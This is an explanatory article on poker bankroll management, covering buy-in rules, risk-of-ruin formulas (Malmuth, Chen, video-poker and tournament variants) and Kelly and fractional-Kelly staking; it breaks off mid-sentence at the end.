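# Bankroll management and risk of ruin: sizing stakes to survive variance

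## Bankrolls, swings and buy-in rules

A bankroll is the money a player sets aside for gambling, and the risk of ruin is the probability of ever losing all of it. Bankroll management is the practice of playing for stakes small enough, relative to the bankroll, that a run of bad luck does not use it up and end play. This matters most in games like poker, where a skilled player can expect to profit over time, because a skilled player who goes broke also loses the chance to earn more with the money.

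Good players do go broke. In *The ‘Probability And Statistics’ Of Bad Bankroll Management*, Nathan Gamble (2021) recalls losing his entire $30,000 playing limit Omaha online as a college student. In limit poker the rules fix the size of each bet. A $10-$20 game has $10 bets in the early rounds and $20 bets in the later ones. Players count results in the larger unit, called the big bet. Gamble started at $10-$20 in February, moved up to $30-$60, won more than $15,000 there in a few weeks, and by April was playing $100-$200 against well-known professionals. One day he won over $12,500 by finishing second in a $50 tournament and still ended the day $9,000 down. He finally put his last $10,000 on a $100-$200 table, played scared, and lost it.

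He has since won two World Series of Poker events, so lack of talent is a poor explanation. The stakes are a better one. His $30,000 was worth 1,500 big bets at $10-$20. The roughly $45,000 he had after the good weeks was worth only 225 at $100-$200. The bankroll had grown by half and the game had grown tenfold. (He may also have had no advantage over those opponents at all, which is a separate problem and a harder one.)

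Most of the advice concerns no-limit hold'em, where players can bet all their chips on the table at any time. Two players post forced bets before each hand, and the larger, the big blind (bb), is the unit for wins and losses. A buy-in is the amount a player brings to a cash game, here 100 big blinds, or pays to enter a tournament. The win rate, w, is average profit per 100 hands. The standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of the swings around that average over 100 hands. The operator takes a commission, called rake, from the pots, so the players as a group lose money.

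Expected profit grows in proportion to the number of hands, while swings grow only with its square root. Luck therefore outweighs skill over a short stretch, and its influence fades slowly as the player plays more hands. Galfond's *Variance* gives the example of a live player who wins 5 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 70 bb/100 and plays about 25,000 hands a year. The expected yearly profit is 1,250 big blinds, and the typical swing is about 1,100 (70 × √250). The player has a 13% chance of losing over the year and a 2.5% chance of still being behind after three.

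### Ferguson's rules

In 2006 Chris Ferguson, a former World Series main event champion, set out to turn nothing into $10,000 on Full Tilt Poker, a site whose software his own company had created. Zolotow (2008), in *Bankroll Management for the New Year*, listed the rules Ferguson followed:

- Buy into a cash game or a sit-and-go (a small tournament that starts when its seats fill) for at most 5% of the bankroll. Any buy-in of $2.50 or less is allowed.
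- Enter a multi-table tournament for at most 2% of the bankroll. Any $1 tournament is allowed.
- In a no-limit or pot-limit cash game, leave when the blinds come round if the money on the table is more than 10% of the bankroll.

A limit of 5% of the bankroll per buy-in means holding at least 20 buy-ins, and a 2% limit means holding at least 50. Large tournaments need the bigger reserve because most entries lose, and the profit comes from a few high finishes.

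The 10% rule exists because a no-limit player can lose a whole stack in one hand. Someone who buys in for the full 5% has to leave after slightly more than doubling up. Zolotow thought this was the most questionable of Ferguson's rules because the player has risked 5% or less, is winning, and may be in a very good game, which he saw as the time to try for a big score. He suggested staying, or choosing games that cap the loss on any one hand.

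Chips won an hour ago are as much a part of the bankroll as any other money, so a small original buy-in doesn't reduce the amount at risk. But a good player's profit comes from weak opponents with deep stacks, and leaving them after doubling up means giving up expected profit. The lecturer in a 2015 MIT OpenCourseWare poker course gave a student similar advice: stay if the other players are bad, and change tables after doubling up if they are good.

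### Moving down

A 20-buy-in rule requires a player to keep a reserve and to move to a smaller game after losses, because 5% of a reduced bankroll covers only a smaller buy-in. A player who loses 10 of 20 buy-ins has 10 left at the old stakes, but 20 at half the stakes. In *Starting from Zero*, Ferguson focuses mostly on moving down, writing that a losing player has "no choice but to drop down to a smaller game" and can rebuild there.

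Ferguson had to move down in stakes repeatedly. He told Harrison, in *NBC National Heads-Up Poker Champion Chris Ferguson*, that he reached $10,000 after 18 months and went on to about $28,000, where he played a few hands of $25-$50 no-limit. Then he started losing. Under his rules, he moved down to $10-$20, and then to $5-$10 when the account hit $15,000. By the time of the interview in 2008, he had lost two thirds of the money but was still playing, with about $9,000 left, and he expected that he might have to drop to $2-$4. At fixed stakes, meaning the same size of game whatever happens to the bankroll, a $19,000 loss at $25-$50 would have been an ordinary bad run of 380 big blinds, or less than four full buy-ins.

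Ferguson's 5 percent rule limited him to a buy-in of $1,400 from his $28,000 bankroll, which is only 28 big blinds at $25-$50. He could follow the rule only by buying in short, and his bankroll covered fewer than six full buy-ins of 100 big blinds. "Twenty buy-ins" can therefore mean very different reserves, depending on how much the player brings to the table.

Because of the small-stakes exceptions, the percentages no longer limit buy-ins once the bankroll falls below $50 (5% of $50 is $2.50, and 2% is $1), so the player can go broke. Ferguson went broke repeatedly in the early months, and the first $2 he took to a cash table lasted eight hands. In principle, a player who always cuts stakes in proportion to the bankroll never reaches zero (the idea behind Kelly betting, covered in a later section), but real games have a minimum stake.

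Pride is the harder obstacle to moving down in stakes. Ferguson wrote that many players treat moving down as failure, stay at the same stakes to win the money back, and go on tilt (play badly out of frustration). He himself found $5-$10 games boring after playing $25-$50.

### Other versions of the rules

Later guidance recommends larger bankrolls, especially for tournaments. *Tournaments*, a set of slides from the MIT OpenCourseWare course, lists bankrolls meant to limit the risk of ruin to 2%. In *Bankroll Management*, a 2021 magazine column, Little, a professional player and coach, gives higher minimums and suggests about double those amounts for anyone playing for a living.

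| Game | Ferguson | MIT OpenCourseWare | Little |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-limit cash game | 20 buy-ins | 20 buy-ins | 30 buy-ins |
| Limit cash game | 20 buy-ins | 300 big bets | 300 big bets |
| Sit-and-go or single table | 20 entries | 30 entries | 50 entries |
| Multi-table tournament | 50 entries | 50–100 entries | 100 entries |

Little adds that players who buy in for less than 100 big blinds need more buy-ins, because they get all their money in more often and with a smaller advantage. This applies to Ferguson at $25-$50.

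The MIT figures assume "solid winning play", typical variance, and a player who never changes stakes. The lecturer pointed out that people forget the last assumption. Moving down after losses reduces the risk of ruin below 2%, while a player who wins and moves up takes on a new 2% risk at the new level. He thought 2% was too high and usually doubled the figures. He didn't say how solid the winning has to be, though the risk depends heavily on it, as the formula in the next section shows. Mitchell (2026) is more open about assumptions in *Poker Bankroll Management*, which gives simulated risks of ruin for cash games and tournaments along with the parameters and code.

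Evidence from actual careers is thin. Card Player's *Why Do So Many Poker Pros Die Broke?* concedes that there are no reliable statistics on how many professionals end up broke. Caro's *One way poker winners go broke* describes skilled players who spent their bankrolls rather than losing them at the table.

Not every professional accepts the rules. Matt Berkey said in Card Player's *Poker Stories Podcast With Matt Berkey* that he had been "functionally broke" five or six times and saw little point in being careful with $20,000. He argued that a player who grinds upward from that amount may stay at small stakes forever, while one who takes a huge risk has a decent chance of reaching the next level. Berkey is one of the people for whom this worked, but he has a point if we use the MIT lecturer's definition of a bankroll, which is the amount a player would have to lose to never play again. For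 a professional, that includes whatever friends and backers would lend. Berkey could lose $20,000 and start over, so by that definition it was never his whole bankroll.

PokerNews' *Poker Streamer Risks Big Chunk of His Net Worth* (2026) reported in November that Kevin Martin was putting half of his net worth into one $100,000 buy-in. Under Ferguson's 2% limit, he would need a bankroll of $5 million. Whether Martin was reckless depends partly on how easily a streamer can earn the money back.

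Players can also reduce their exposure without changing games. *Gambling as Work* (Weidner, 2023) notes that professionals often play partly with investors' money, an arrangement called staking. In the common deal described in the MIT slides, the investor bears all of the losses and takes half of the profit. Such a deal makes sense for a tournament like the World Series main event, which has a $10,000 buy-in and, according to the slides, calls for a bankroll of over $1 million.

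### Knowing whether there is an edge

All of these reserves are for winning players. A losing player's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of hands played, while the swings grow only with the square root of that number, so good luck can't offset the losses indefinitely. A bigger bankroll only delays ruin. Someone losing 5 bb/100 at fixed stakes with 2,000 big blinds will last 40,000 hands on average, and doubling the bankroll doubles that to 80,000. Even a break-even player eventually goes broke at fixed stakes if the opponents have unlimited money.

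So a player needs to know w, which is very hard to measure. Suppose σ is 90 bb per 100 hands. A record of 100,000 hands contains 1,000 blocks of 100, so the standard error of the measured win rate is 90/√1,000, or about 2.8 bb/100. If a player has won 5 bb/100 over those hands, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.6 to 10.6 bb/100, so the true win rate could still be negative. Playing that many hands at Galfond's live pace takes four years. Tournament returns are even harder to measure. According to Poker Academy's *Poker variance in tournaments*, a player whose true return is 20% per entry will measure it only to within ±63 percentage points after 500 tournaments with 500 entrants each.

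The best data on this come from *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015), which uses purchased records of online no-limit hold'em from October 2009 to September 2010. The records cover 456 million player-hands (one player taking part in one hand) from more than 600,000 accounts, at tables with big blinds of $0.25, $2 and $10. Only 32% of the players were ahead after rake. That figure overstates how many had an edge, because more than half of the accounts played fewer than 100 hands, and many players without an edge can be ahead after so few hands by luck.

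Potter van Loon and colleagues then took everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, ranked them by win rate before rake, and followed them through the next six. Weighted by hands played, the top tenth's win rate fell from 32.7 bb/100 in the first six months to 5.1 in the second. Their simple average across players in the first six months was 34.7.

The top tenth's lead in the ranking period was also about what luck would produce. The median record in that period was 2,245 hands, which gives a standard error of 19 bb/100 with a σ of 90. If every player had been equally good, chance alone would have put the top tenth about 33 bb/100 above the average. Skill still played some part, because in the second half-year the top tenth won 5.1 bb/100 while the bottom tenth lost 5.9. But the 5.1 is before rake, which came to about 6.6 bb/100 across the whole sample. Tight players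 pay less rake because they put less into pots, but the site must still have taken a good part of the top group's advantage.

A regression shows the same for individual players. Each extra 1 bb/100 in the first half-year predicted only 0.167 bb/100 more in the second, so a player who had won 20 bb/100 should have expected about 6.6, again before rake. The slope is low because noise in the earlier record pulls it towards zero, not because skill fades. When the researchers corrected for noise, using equal numbers of hands from each player, the slopes were between 0.86 and 1.11. Skill was close to constant, but the records measured it poorly. Longer records are more reliable than this slope implies.

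Zolotow observed in *Variance*, a later Card Player column, that people often start keeping records during a good streak, which makes their estimates worse. He distrusted online calculators that turn a win rate and σ into likely results, partly because poker results do not follow a bell curve. That objection is weak for cash games, where totals over many thousands of hands do approach a bell curve. His stronger objection is that the win rate changes with who is at the table. A player with a great edge over three weak opponents has a small edge over a single weak opponent and none when there are no weak opponents.

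Moving down in stakes matters more than the exact number of buy-ins. A reserve of 20 or 30 protects a player with a real edge, but a player without one will eventually lose it. Dropping to a smaller game helps both. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer noted that losing at a given level correlates strongly with not being good enough for it, so the drop often puts players at the level where they should have been. A player who stays until it's clear that the losses weren't just bad luck may need 100,000 hands, and could well go broke before then.

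## Calculating the probability of going broke: Malmuth, and Chen and Ankenman

A 20-buy-in rule sets the same bankroll for a player who wins 1 bb/100 as for one who wins 10, although the weaker player is far more likely to go broke. Poker writers have tried to account for this by calculating the bankroll from the win rate w and the standard deviation σ. Mason Malmuth published a popular method in the 1980s, but it understates the risk. Bill Chen posted a better formula in 1997, and he and Jerrod Ankenman later devoted part of a book to the subject.

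### Malmuth's worst case

Malmuth's *Gambling Theory and Other Topics* first appeared in 1987. His method starts from a player's result after N hours. The expected profit is wN and the typical swing is σ√N. Results more than three standard deviations below expectation turn up only about once in 740 times, so Malmuth treats that level as the worst practical result:

worst result = wN − 3σ√N

Early on the swings outgrow the profit, and later the profit catches up, so the worst result sinks to a lowest point and then recovers. Calculus puts the lowest point at N = 9σ²/(4w²) hours. The loss at that point is the bankroll, B, that Malmuth recommends:

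B = 9σ²/(4w)

A limit player who wins 1 big bet an hour with a standard deviation of 10 needs 225 big bets. Malmuth's own example was a blackjack card counter who wins 0.783 units an hour with a standard deviation of 10.9 and needs 341 units. The example comes from a letter he wrote to *Blackjack Forum* magazine in 1988. Hall (1991) quotes and criticizes the letter in *Risk of Ruin*.

Hall objected that this is the worst result to expect after N hours for someone with an infinite bankroll. If the limit player loses all 225 big bets in the first 100 hours, play is over, even if the next 125 hours would have won 100 of them back. Malmuth's calculation covers only the result at hour 225, when this player would be down 125 big bets, and so treats the bankroll as sufficient. Weideman (1997), in *Bankroll Requirements*, made the same objection on Usenet, comparing the player to a random walker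 who steps past an absorbing barrier (a level from which there is no return) and then walks back. The argument had started on the forum of Two Plus Two, Malmuth's publisher. Malmuth did not reply in the Usenet thread.

### Chen's formula

Chen did reply, but at first he put the bankroll in the wrong half of the fraction, so his formula made ruin more likely with a bigger bankroll. He corrected the formula about twenty minutes later and posted a derivation the next day.

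The calculation begins with the gambler's ruin problem, which dates from the 17th century. A gambler bets one unit at a time, wins each bet with probability p, and stops only when broke. Let x be the probability of ever going broke with a bankroll of one unit. To go broke, a gambler with B units must first drop to B − 1 units, then to B − 2, and so on to zero. The bets are independent, so each drop has probability x, and the risk of ruin is R = x^B.

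To find x, Chen looked at the first bet. With probability 1 − p the gambler loses it and is broke. With probability p the gambler wins, has two units, and must now lose both, which has probability x². So

x = (1 − p) + px²

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = (1 − p)/p. For a gambler without an edge the answer is 1, and ruin is certain. For a gambler with an edge it is (1 − p)/p, which gives

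R = ((1 − p)/p)^B

Chen didn't explain why the smaller solution is the right one. Whelan (2025) settles the question with a longer derivation in *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*. He solves the problem for a gambler who stops at a target, then raises the target without limit. In his example, a gambler with 100 units wins 50.5% of the time, an edge of 1% of each bet. The chance of going broke is at most 13.5%, however high the target.

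Poker players don't bet on coins, so the last step is to replace p with w and σ. Write the coin's edge as ε, so that p = (1 + ε)/2. Then (1 − p)/p is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which for a small edge is very close to exp(−2ε), and R is close to exp(−2εB). Over n bets the gambler's expected profit is w = nε and the variance σ² is close to n. The edge ε is therefore w/σ², and

R = exp(−2wB/σ²)

The formula works for poker because the total of many hands behaves like the total of many small coin bets with the same average and variance. It gives the same answer whether a player measures w and σ per hour or per 100 hands, because w and σ² both grow in proportion to time. Changing the unit is therefore a useful check on any ruin formula. Hall tried this on one published by the blackjack writer George C., and the answer fell from 14% to 2.5% when he switched from hours to hundreds of hours.

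Weideman had built a formula from a coin game in which the player wins or loses about 10 big bets each hour and wins 55% of the time. He said that real results don't look like that. For a risk of 0.14%, his formula gives a bankroll of 331 big bets, and Chen's gives 329. Weideman showed that the two formulas become the same when σ is much larger than w, as it always is in poker.

Putting Malmuth's bankroll into Chen's formula gives an exponent of −4.5 for every player, which means a 1.1% risk of ruin, eight times the 0.14% probability of a three-sigma event. The difference in percentage points is larger for players who accept more risk. Weideman calculated that a bankroll with a 25% risk under Malmuth's method actually has a risk of about 80%. The table uses w = 1 and σ = 10.

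| Bankroll (big bets) | Chance of being that far down at the worst hour | Chance of ever going broke |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25% | 80% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 13.5% |
| 225 | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| 329 | 0.014% | 0.14% |

A longer formula shows where the missing risk comes from. The probability of going broke within N hours is

R(N) = Φ((−B − wN)/(σ√N)) + exp(−2wB/σ²) × Φ((−B + wN)/(σ√N))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below z standard deviations. The term before the plus sign is Malmuth's: players who would be down at least B at hour N. The term after it adds those who hit zero earlier and would have climbed back by then. At hour 225 they come to 0.14% and 0.55%. Malmuth's method therefore misses about four in five of the players who have already gone broke, plus everyone who goes broke later.

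Malmuth was wrong about the risk attached to his bankrolls, but they are still usable. They depend on σ²/w, as they should, and a 1.1% risk is lower than many players accept.

### Buy-ins at a no-limit table

For a no-limit player with w = 5 bb/100, an assumed σ of 90 bb/100 and 20 buy-ins (2,000 big blinds), the exponent is −2 × 5 × 2,000/8,100, or −2.47, and R is 8.5%. If the same player wins only 2.5 bb/100, R is 29%.

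| Win rate (bb/100) | 20 buy-ins | 30 buy-ins | 50 buy-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 48% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 16% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |

Because the bankroll is in the exponent, doubling it squares the risk, so a 10% risk becomes 1%. Halving the win rate doubles the bankroll needed for a given risk, and doubling σ quadruples it.

The MIT slides pair 20 buy-ins with a 2% risk for "solid winning play". With a σ of 90 bb/100, that requires a very high win rate of about 8 bb/100. Their figure of 300 big bets for limit poker leaves more margin. With a σ of 10 big bets an hour, a player needs to win only about 0.65 big bets an hour for the same 2% risk.

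Card Player's *Bankroll Basics* warns that people repeat such figures without stating the win rate they assume. A limit player who fixes a leak and goes from losing 0.1 big bets an hour to winning 0.1 still needs an enormous bankroll, about 2,300 big bets for a 1% risk of ruin by Chen's formula. With 300, the player goes broke 55% of the time. The column also points out that a terrible opponent can increase the swings and still make ruin less likely. If one joins the no-limit game and raises w from 5 to 8 and σ from 90 to 100, the risk with 20 buy-ins falls from 8.5% to 4.1%.

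### An uncertain win rate

These calculations treat w as known, but win rates are hard to measure. Chen and Ankenman address this problem in *The Mathematics of Poker* (2006), whose Part IV covers risk. *Book Review* (2007), a post on the Econophysics blog, says the reviewer had never read a better explanation of risk of ruin, typos aside, and also praises the book's Bayesian approach. In a Bayesian calculation, a player assigns a probability to each possible win rate and averages the risk of ruin over them, weighted by those probabilities.

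Averaging the risk of ruin over a player's possible win rates gives a different answer from calculating it at the average win rate. Suppose a player's true win rate is 0, 5 or 10 bb/100, with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼. The average is 5, for which 20 buy-ins carry a risk of 8.5%. But the risks at the three win rates are 100%, 8.5% and 0.7%, and their weighted average is about 29%. Most of that comes from the chance that the player only breaks even. The chance that the player wins 10 bb/100 does little to offset it, because the risk at 5 was already low.

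No bankroll can reduce this player's risk of ruin below 25%. A hundred buy-ins would nearly eliminate the risk in the two winning cases but would not reduce it in the break-even case.

Even a long record leaves a player's true win rate uncertain, which raises the estimated risk of going broke. The player in the earlier example had won 5 bb/100 over 100,000 hands, with a standard error of about 2.8. If we take the record at face value and assume the true win rate is normally distributed around 5 with that standard deviation, there is a 4% chance that the player has no edge. The risk of going broke with 20 buy-ins is then about 18%, more than double the risk for a known win rate of 5. This still understates the risk, because people with good records have usually been lucky as well.

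Break-even players can last a long time, though. One with 20 buy-ins has about a 48% chance of going broke in the first 100,000 hands. In Whelan's coin-toss example, a gambler with 100 units who plays a fair game until reaching 400 or zero needs 30,000 tosses on average, and Whelan asks whether anyone would really play that long. A player can notice the poor results in that time and move down or quit, so the 25% floor applies only to someone who does neither.

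### Lopsided payoffs

Chen's formula uses only the average and the variance, so it treats a large win and a large loss as equally dangerous. This shortcut is reasonable for cash games but poor for tournaments, where a player loses one buy-in at a time and occasionally wins many.

Video poker has the same shape, and gamblers worked out an answer there in the late 1990s. According to Dunbar (2017), in the mailing-list post *Re: Double double bonus*, a gambler known as jazbo shared the equation privately a few months before Evgeny Sorokin posted it on a blackjack website in early 1999. It is

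R = exp(−αB), where α is the positive number for which E[exp(−αX)] = 1

Here X is the result of one game in buy-ins, and E means the average over all possible results. Chen's coin argument still applies: a player who can lose only one buy-in at a time must fall by one buy-in B times to go broke, so R is still x^B, with x = exp(−α). Only the equation for x changes. If a win brings a profit of K buy-ins, a player who starts with one buy-in and wins the first game then has K + 1 to lose, so x = (1 − p) + px^(K+1).

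In a 100-player, winner-take-all tournament with no rake, an average player wins 1% of the time. A good player who wins 1.5% of the time has an expected profit of half a buy-in per entry. Solving the equation gives α = 0.00885, so a 5% risk of ruin requires about 339 buy-ins. Chen's formula, with a variance of 147.75, gives 443. This is too high because most of the variance comes from the wins.

Even 339 is far above the 100 entries that Little recommends, which would leave this player with a 41% risk. Real tournaments pay many places, which reduces the swings, but the required bankroll is also very sensitive to skill. A player who wins 1.2% of the time needs about 787 buy-ins. *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (Gilbert, 2009) describes a model by Chen and Ankenman in which a player has the same chance of doubling up at every stage of a tournament. In that model, winning 1.5%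 of the time corresponds to a 53.1% chance of each doubling, and winning 1.2% to a 51.4% chance. This difference of less than two percentage points in the chance of doubling, which nobody could detect at the table, more than doubles the bankroll the player needs.

Chen's formula exaggerates the danger of games with rare, big wins, but these games are still risky because the bankroll has to last through long losing runs between wins. Whelan compared games with the same 1% edge, for a gambler who stakes 1% of the starting bankroll each time and stops after tripling it. The gambler goes broke 13% of the time if a win pays the same as the stake, 34% if it pays twice the stake, and 64% if it pays 20 times the stake. A gambler who played the last game forever, with no target, would go broke about 90% of the time.

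For games with frequent small wins and rare large losses, Chen's formula underestimates the bankroll needed. The simple argument also fails for these games, because a single loss can take a player's bankroll from above zero to below it. Katriel (2012), in *Gambler's ruin probability*, derived an exact formula for games with payoffs in whole units, including these games, but using it generally requires solving an equation by computer.

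### Withdrawals, time limits and changing stakes

These calculations assume conditions that few players fully meet: the player never changes stakes, never adds or withdraws money, plays forever, and gets results that are independent from one hour to the next.

Professionals withdraw money to live on. Dunbar points out that a regular salary is easy to include in the calculation because it just reduces the win rate. If a player winning 5 bb/100 spends half of it, the effective win rate is 2.5 and the risk of ruin with 20 buy-ins is 29%. One-off withdrawals also raise the risk. A Card Player column describes someone playing $5-$10 limit with $1,000, or 100 big bets, who wins $500 and considers cashing it out. With w = 1 and σ = 10, the win has cut the risk of ruin from 13.5% to 5%, and withdrawing the $500 would return it to 13.5%. A player who always withdraws everything above a fixed bankroll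 will eventually go broke, however large the edge.

For a winning player, most of the risk of ruin comes early, so the assumption of endless play matters less than it seems to. The 5 bb/100 player with 20 buy-ins has a total risk of 8.5%, of which just under 4% comes in the first 25,000 hands and about 8% in the first 100,000. The assumption matters more for short trips. Dunbar once wanted to play a $10 video poker game with a positive expectation, for which the lifetime bankroll at a 1% risk was around $300,000. He didn't want to take that much to a casino for three days, so he wrote a program to calculate the short-term figure. In another of his examples, a weekend gambler who takes $5,000 to a $5 game and plans to play for 12 hours has about a 70% chance of running out of money, and a 34% chance of doing so within three hours.

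Serious Poker's review of *Gambling Theory and Other Topics* (1997) questioned whether hourly poker results are independent and normally distributed. Assuming independence is the more serious problem in cash games. Players who tilt after losing have a lower win rate when their bankroll is shrinking, so their risk of ruin is higher than the formula gives. A win rate averaged over good and bad days doesn't show this drop.

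Moving down in stakes can greatly reduce the risk of ruin. Suppose the 5 bb/100 player starts with 20 buy-ins, moves to a game half the size after losing 10 of them, and stays there. The chance of ever losing those 10 is 29%. The remaining money is worth 20 buy-ins in the smaller game, where the risk of ruin is 8.5% if the win rate in big blinds is the same. Multiplying the two gives an overall risk of 2.5%, the same as starting with 30 buy-ins and never changing stakes. Moving down again after further losses would reduce the risk further.

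## Kelly and fractional-Kelly betting

A player who cared only about avoiding ruin would stay in the smallest game available and make very little money. Keeping the chance of ruin below a limit is a separate aim from making capital grow as fast as possible. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs published a rule for choosing stakes that maximize growth.

The rule reached gamblers through Edward Thorp, the mathematician who worked out card counting in blackjack. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (2006) places Kelly's rule between two extremes. With a coin that pays even money and wins 53% of the time, staking everything on every toss gives the highest expected capital, 1.79 times the starting amount after ten tosses. That average comes entirely from the 0.17% chance of winning all ten tosses and holding 1,024 times the starting amount. In every other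 case the gambler is broke. At the other extreme, making the smallest possible bet minimizes both the risk of ruin and the expected profit.

### The Kelly bet

Suppose the gambler stakes the same fraction f of current capital on every toss. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many tosses a share p are wins, so the average growth in the logarithm of capital per toss is

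g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero at

f = 2p − 1

For a coin that wins 53% of tosses at even odds, the Kelly bet is 6% of capital, and Thorp calculates that capital then doubles in about 385 tosses. At stakes above roughly 12%, capital shrinks towards zero in the long run even though every bet has a positive expected profit, because gains and losses multiply. For example, a 20% win and a 20% loss, in either order, leave 96% of the money.

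Most bets are not even-money coins. Let w be the average profit and σ the standard deviation per unit staked. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so when the edge is small compared with the swings

g(f) ≈ fw − f²σ²/2

Expected profit grows in proportion to the stake, while the reduction in growth from variance grows with the square of the stake. If w is the expected profit per unit staked and σ² is the variance of that profit, staking a fraction f = w/σ² of the bankroll maximizes the growth rate, at w²/(2σ²).

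Fractional Kelly means staking a set fraction c of the Kelly bet. Putting f = cw/σ² into the formula gives c(2 − c) times the maximum growth, so half Kelly keeps 75% of that growth and double Kelly reduces it to zero. The approximation stays accurate even for large edges. For a coin in Hakobyan and Lototsky's *Optimal Betting* (2025) that wins 75% of the time, the Kelly bet is half of all capital, and half Kelly keeps 73% of the growth.

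The growth curve is symmetrical around the Kelly stake, so a bettor who wants growth has no reason to stake more than Kelly. Staking 1.5 times Kelly, for example, gives the same growth as half Kelly, but with three times the stake and much bigger swings.

### Drawdowns

Full Kelly is a rough ride. The chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting capital is

x^(2/c − 1)

This is Chen's ruin formula applied to the logarithm of capital. The bankroll is replaced by ln(1/x), the amount the logarithm loses when capital falls to x. The win rate is replaced by the logarithm's average growth per bet, (c − c²/2)w²/σ², and the variance by the variance of that growth, c²w²/σ².

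At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever losing half the starting capital is one in two, and the chance of ever losing 90% is one in ten. At half Kelly the exponent is 3, and the chances drop to one in eight and one in a thousand. The same chances apply to whatever capital the gambler has now, so someone who has built $10,000 into $100,000 at full Kelly has an even chance of falling back to $50,000 at some point. Thorp found that most cautious gamblers who tried Kelly were uncomfortable with how often they had large losses, and cut their stakes.

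A poker player chooses a game instead of a fraction. With a bankroll of B big blinds, one big blind is 1/B of capital, so the game is a full-Kelly bet when

B = σ²/w

If a player sets stakes at full Kelly and then holds them fixed, the ruin formula gives a risk of e⁻², or 13.5%. For stakes fixed at a fraction c of Kelly, the risk is e^(−2/c). The table uses the limit player from the previous section, who wins 1 big bet an hour with a standard deviation of 10.

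| Fraction of Kelly (c) | Bankroll (big bets) | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving, stakes always adjusted | Risk of ruin, stakes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 400 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.44 (Malmuth) | 225 | 69% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 75% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 50% | 13.5% |
| 1.5 | 67 | 75% | 79% | 26% |
| 2 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 37% |

Malmuth's bankroll is a bit more cautious than half Kelly for every player, because it is always 2.25 times σ²/w.

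For a no-limit player who wins 5 bb/100 with a σ of 90, the Kelly bankroll is 1,620 big blinds, or about 16 buy-ins. Under the 20-buy-in rule, this player bets 0.81 of Kelly and doubles the bankroll in about 47,000 hands. At half Kelly, with 32 buy-ins, doubling takes 60,000 hands. But for a player who wins 2 bb/100, the Kelly bankroll is about 40 buy-ins. If that player constantly adjusts stakes to hold exactly 20 buy-ins, the bets are double Kelly and the bankroll doesn't grow in the long run.

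The Kelly formula assumes that the edge is the same at every stake, as it is when betting on a coin toss. In poker, the edge shrinks as the stakes rise because bigger games have better players. If doubling the stakes halves the win rate in big blinds, the player earns the same amount of money with twice the swings, and should stay at the lower stakes regardless of bankroll.

### How a proportional bettor goes broke

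A proportional bettor never reaches zero as long as the stakes can keep shrinking. Once capital falls below what the smallest game requires, the bettor is playing at fixed stakes and can go broke. This risk is small if the starting capital is large. A full-Kelly player who starts with 32 times the bankroll required for the smallest game has about a 0.7% chance of eventually going broke. Half Kelly requires a larger bankroll for the same game, and a player who starts with 32 times that amount has a less than one-in-a-million chance.

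Overestimating the edge is more dangerous. Suppose a break-even player believes their win rate, w, is 5 bb/100 and stakes full Kelly on that belief. The bankroll's growth rate is then −w²/(2σ²). It typically halves every 45,000 hands, the same number of hands in which the player expected it to double.

Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart worked out how small capital can get before accepting a given gamble becomes reckless, in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness* (2009). In their model gambles arrive one at a time, and the gambler can accept or decline each one without knowing what will come next. Bankruptcy means capital shrinking towards zero. Each gamble X has a critical wealth W, at which accepting it gives zero growth:

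E[ln(1 + X/W)] = 0

For a coin flip that wins $120 or loses $100, the critical wealth is $600. A win multiplies $600 by 6/5, to $720, and a loss multiplies it by 5/6, to $500, so one of each in those proportions returns the gambler to $600. With $400, the multipliers are 1.3 and 0.75, so a win and a loss together leave 97.5% of the starting capital.

A gambler who declines every gamble whose critical wealth exceeds their current capital is safe from bankruptcy under any sequence of offers. Foster and Hart proved that if a rule sets lower thresholds, some sequence of offers can bankrupt the gambler.

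The Kelly bankroll for the same flip, which makes capital grow fastest, is $1,200. Thorp's formula for uneven payoffs divides the expected profit, $10, by the product of the win and the loss, 12,000, which gives one flip for every $1,200 of capital. The critical wealth, which is enough to avoid bankruptcy, is half that, $600, because growth falls to zero at double the Kelly stake. For the 5 bb/100 player, the critical wealth is only about eight buy-ins, and it protects only players who move down in stakes as soon as they fall below it. A player who started with that bankroll and never changed stakes would go broke 37% of the time.

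### Why people bet less than Kelly

In *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) write that two main criticisms of Kelly betting are its large short-term risk and its sensitivity to errors in the estimated edge.

Short-term risk is a reason to bet less than the Kelly stake, because near the peak of the growth curve a smaller stake reduces variance a lot and growth only a little. Hakobyan and Lototsky suggest maximizing growth minus a penalty for its variance. With the 75% coin and a penalty weight of 1, the stake falls from 50% of capital to about 20%, growth per toss falls from 0.13 to 0.08, and the variance falls from 0.22 to 0.03. The choice of weight depends on how much variance the bettor will accept.

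Errors in the edge matter more, because overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. A gambler who thinks the edge is half its true size stakes half Kelly and loses a quarter of the growth, while one who thinks it is twice its true size stakes double Kelly and loses all the growth. Lillo and colleagues simulate an investor who divides money between a stock and a bond paying 5% per period. The stock rises by half or falls by a third with equal chances, and the Kelly share is 20%. An investor who believes that the stock triples or falls by two thirds puts in 46%, or 2.3 times Kelly. That investor's money grows by about 4.7% per period on a logarithmic scale, less than the 4.9% from the bond alone.

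A gambler who knows roughly how noisy the estimate is can correct for it. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, supposes that true edges vary around zero with a standard deviation of s, and that the measured edge has a standard error of τ. The fraction of Kelly that gives the fastest growth is then

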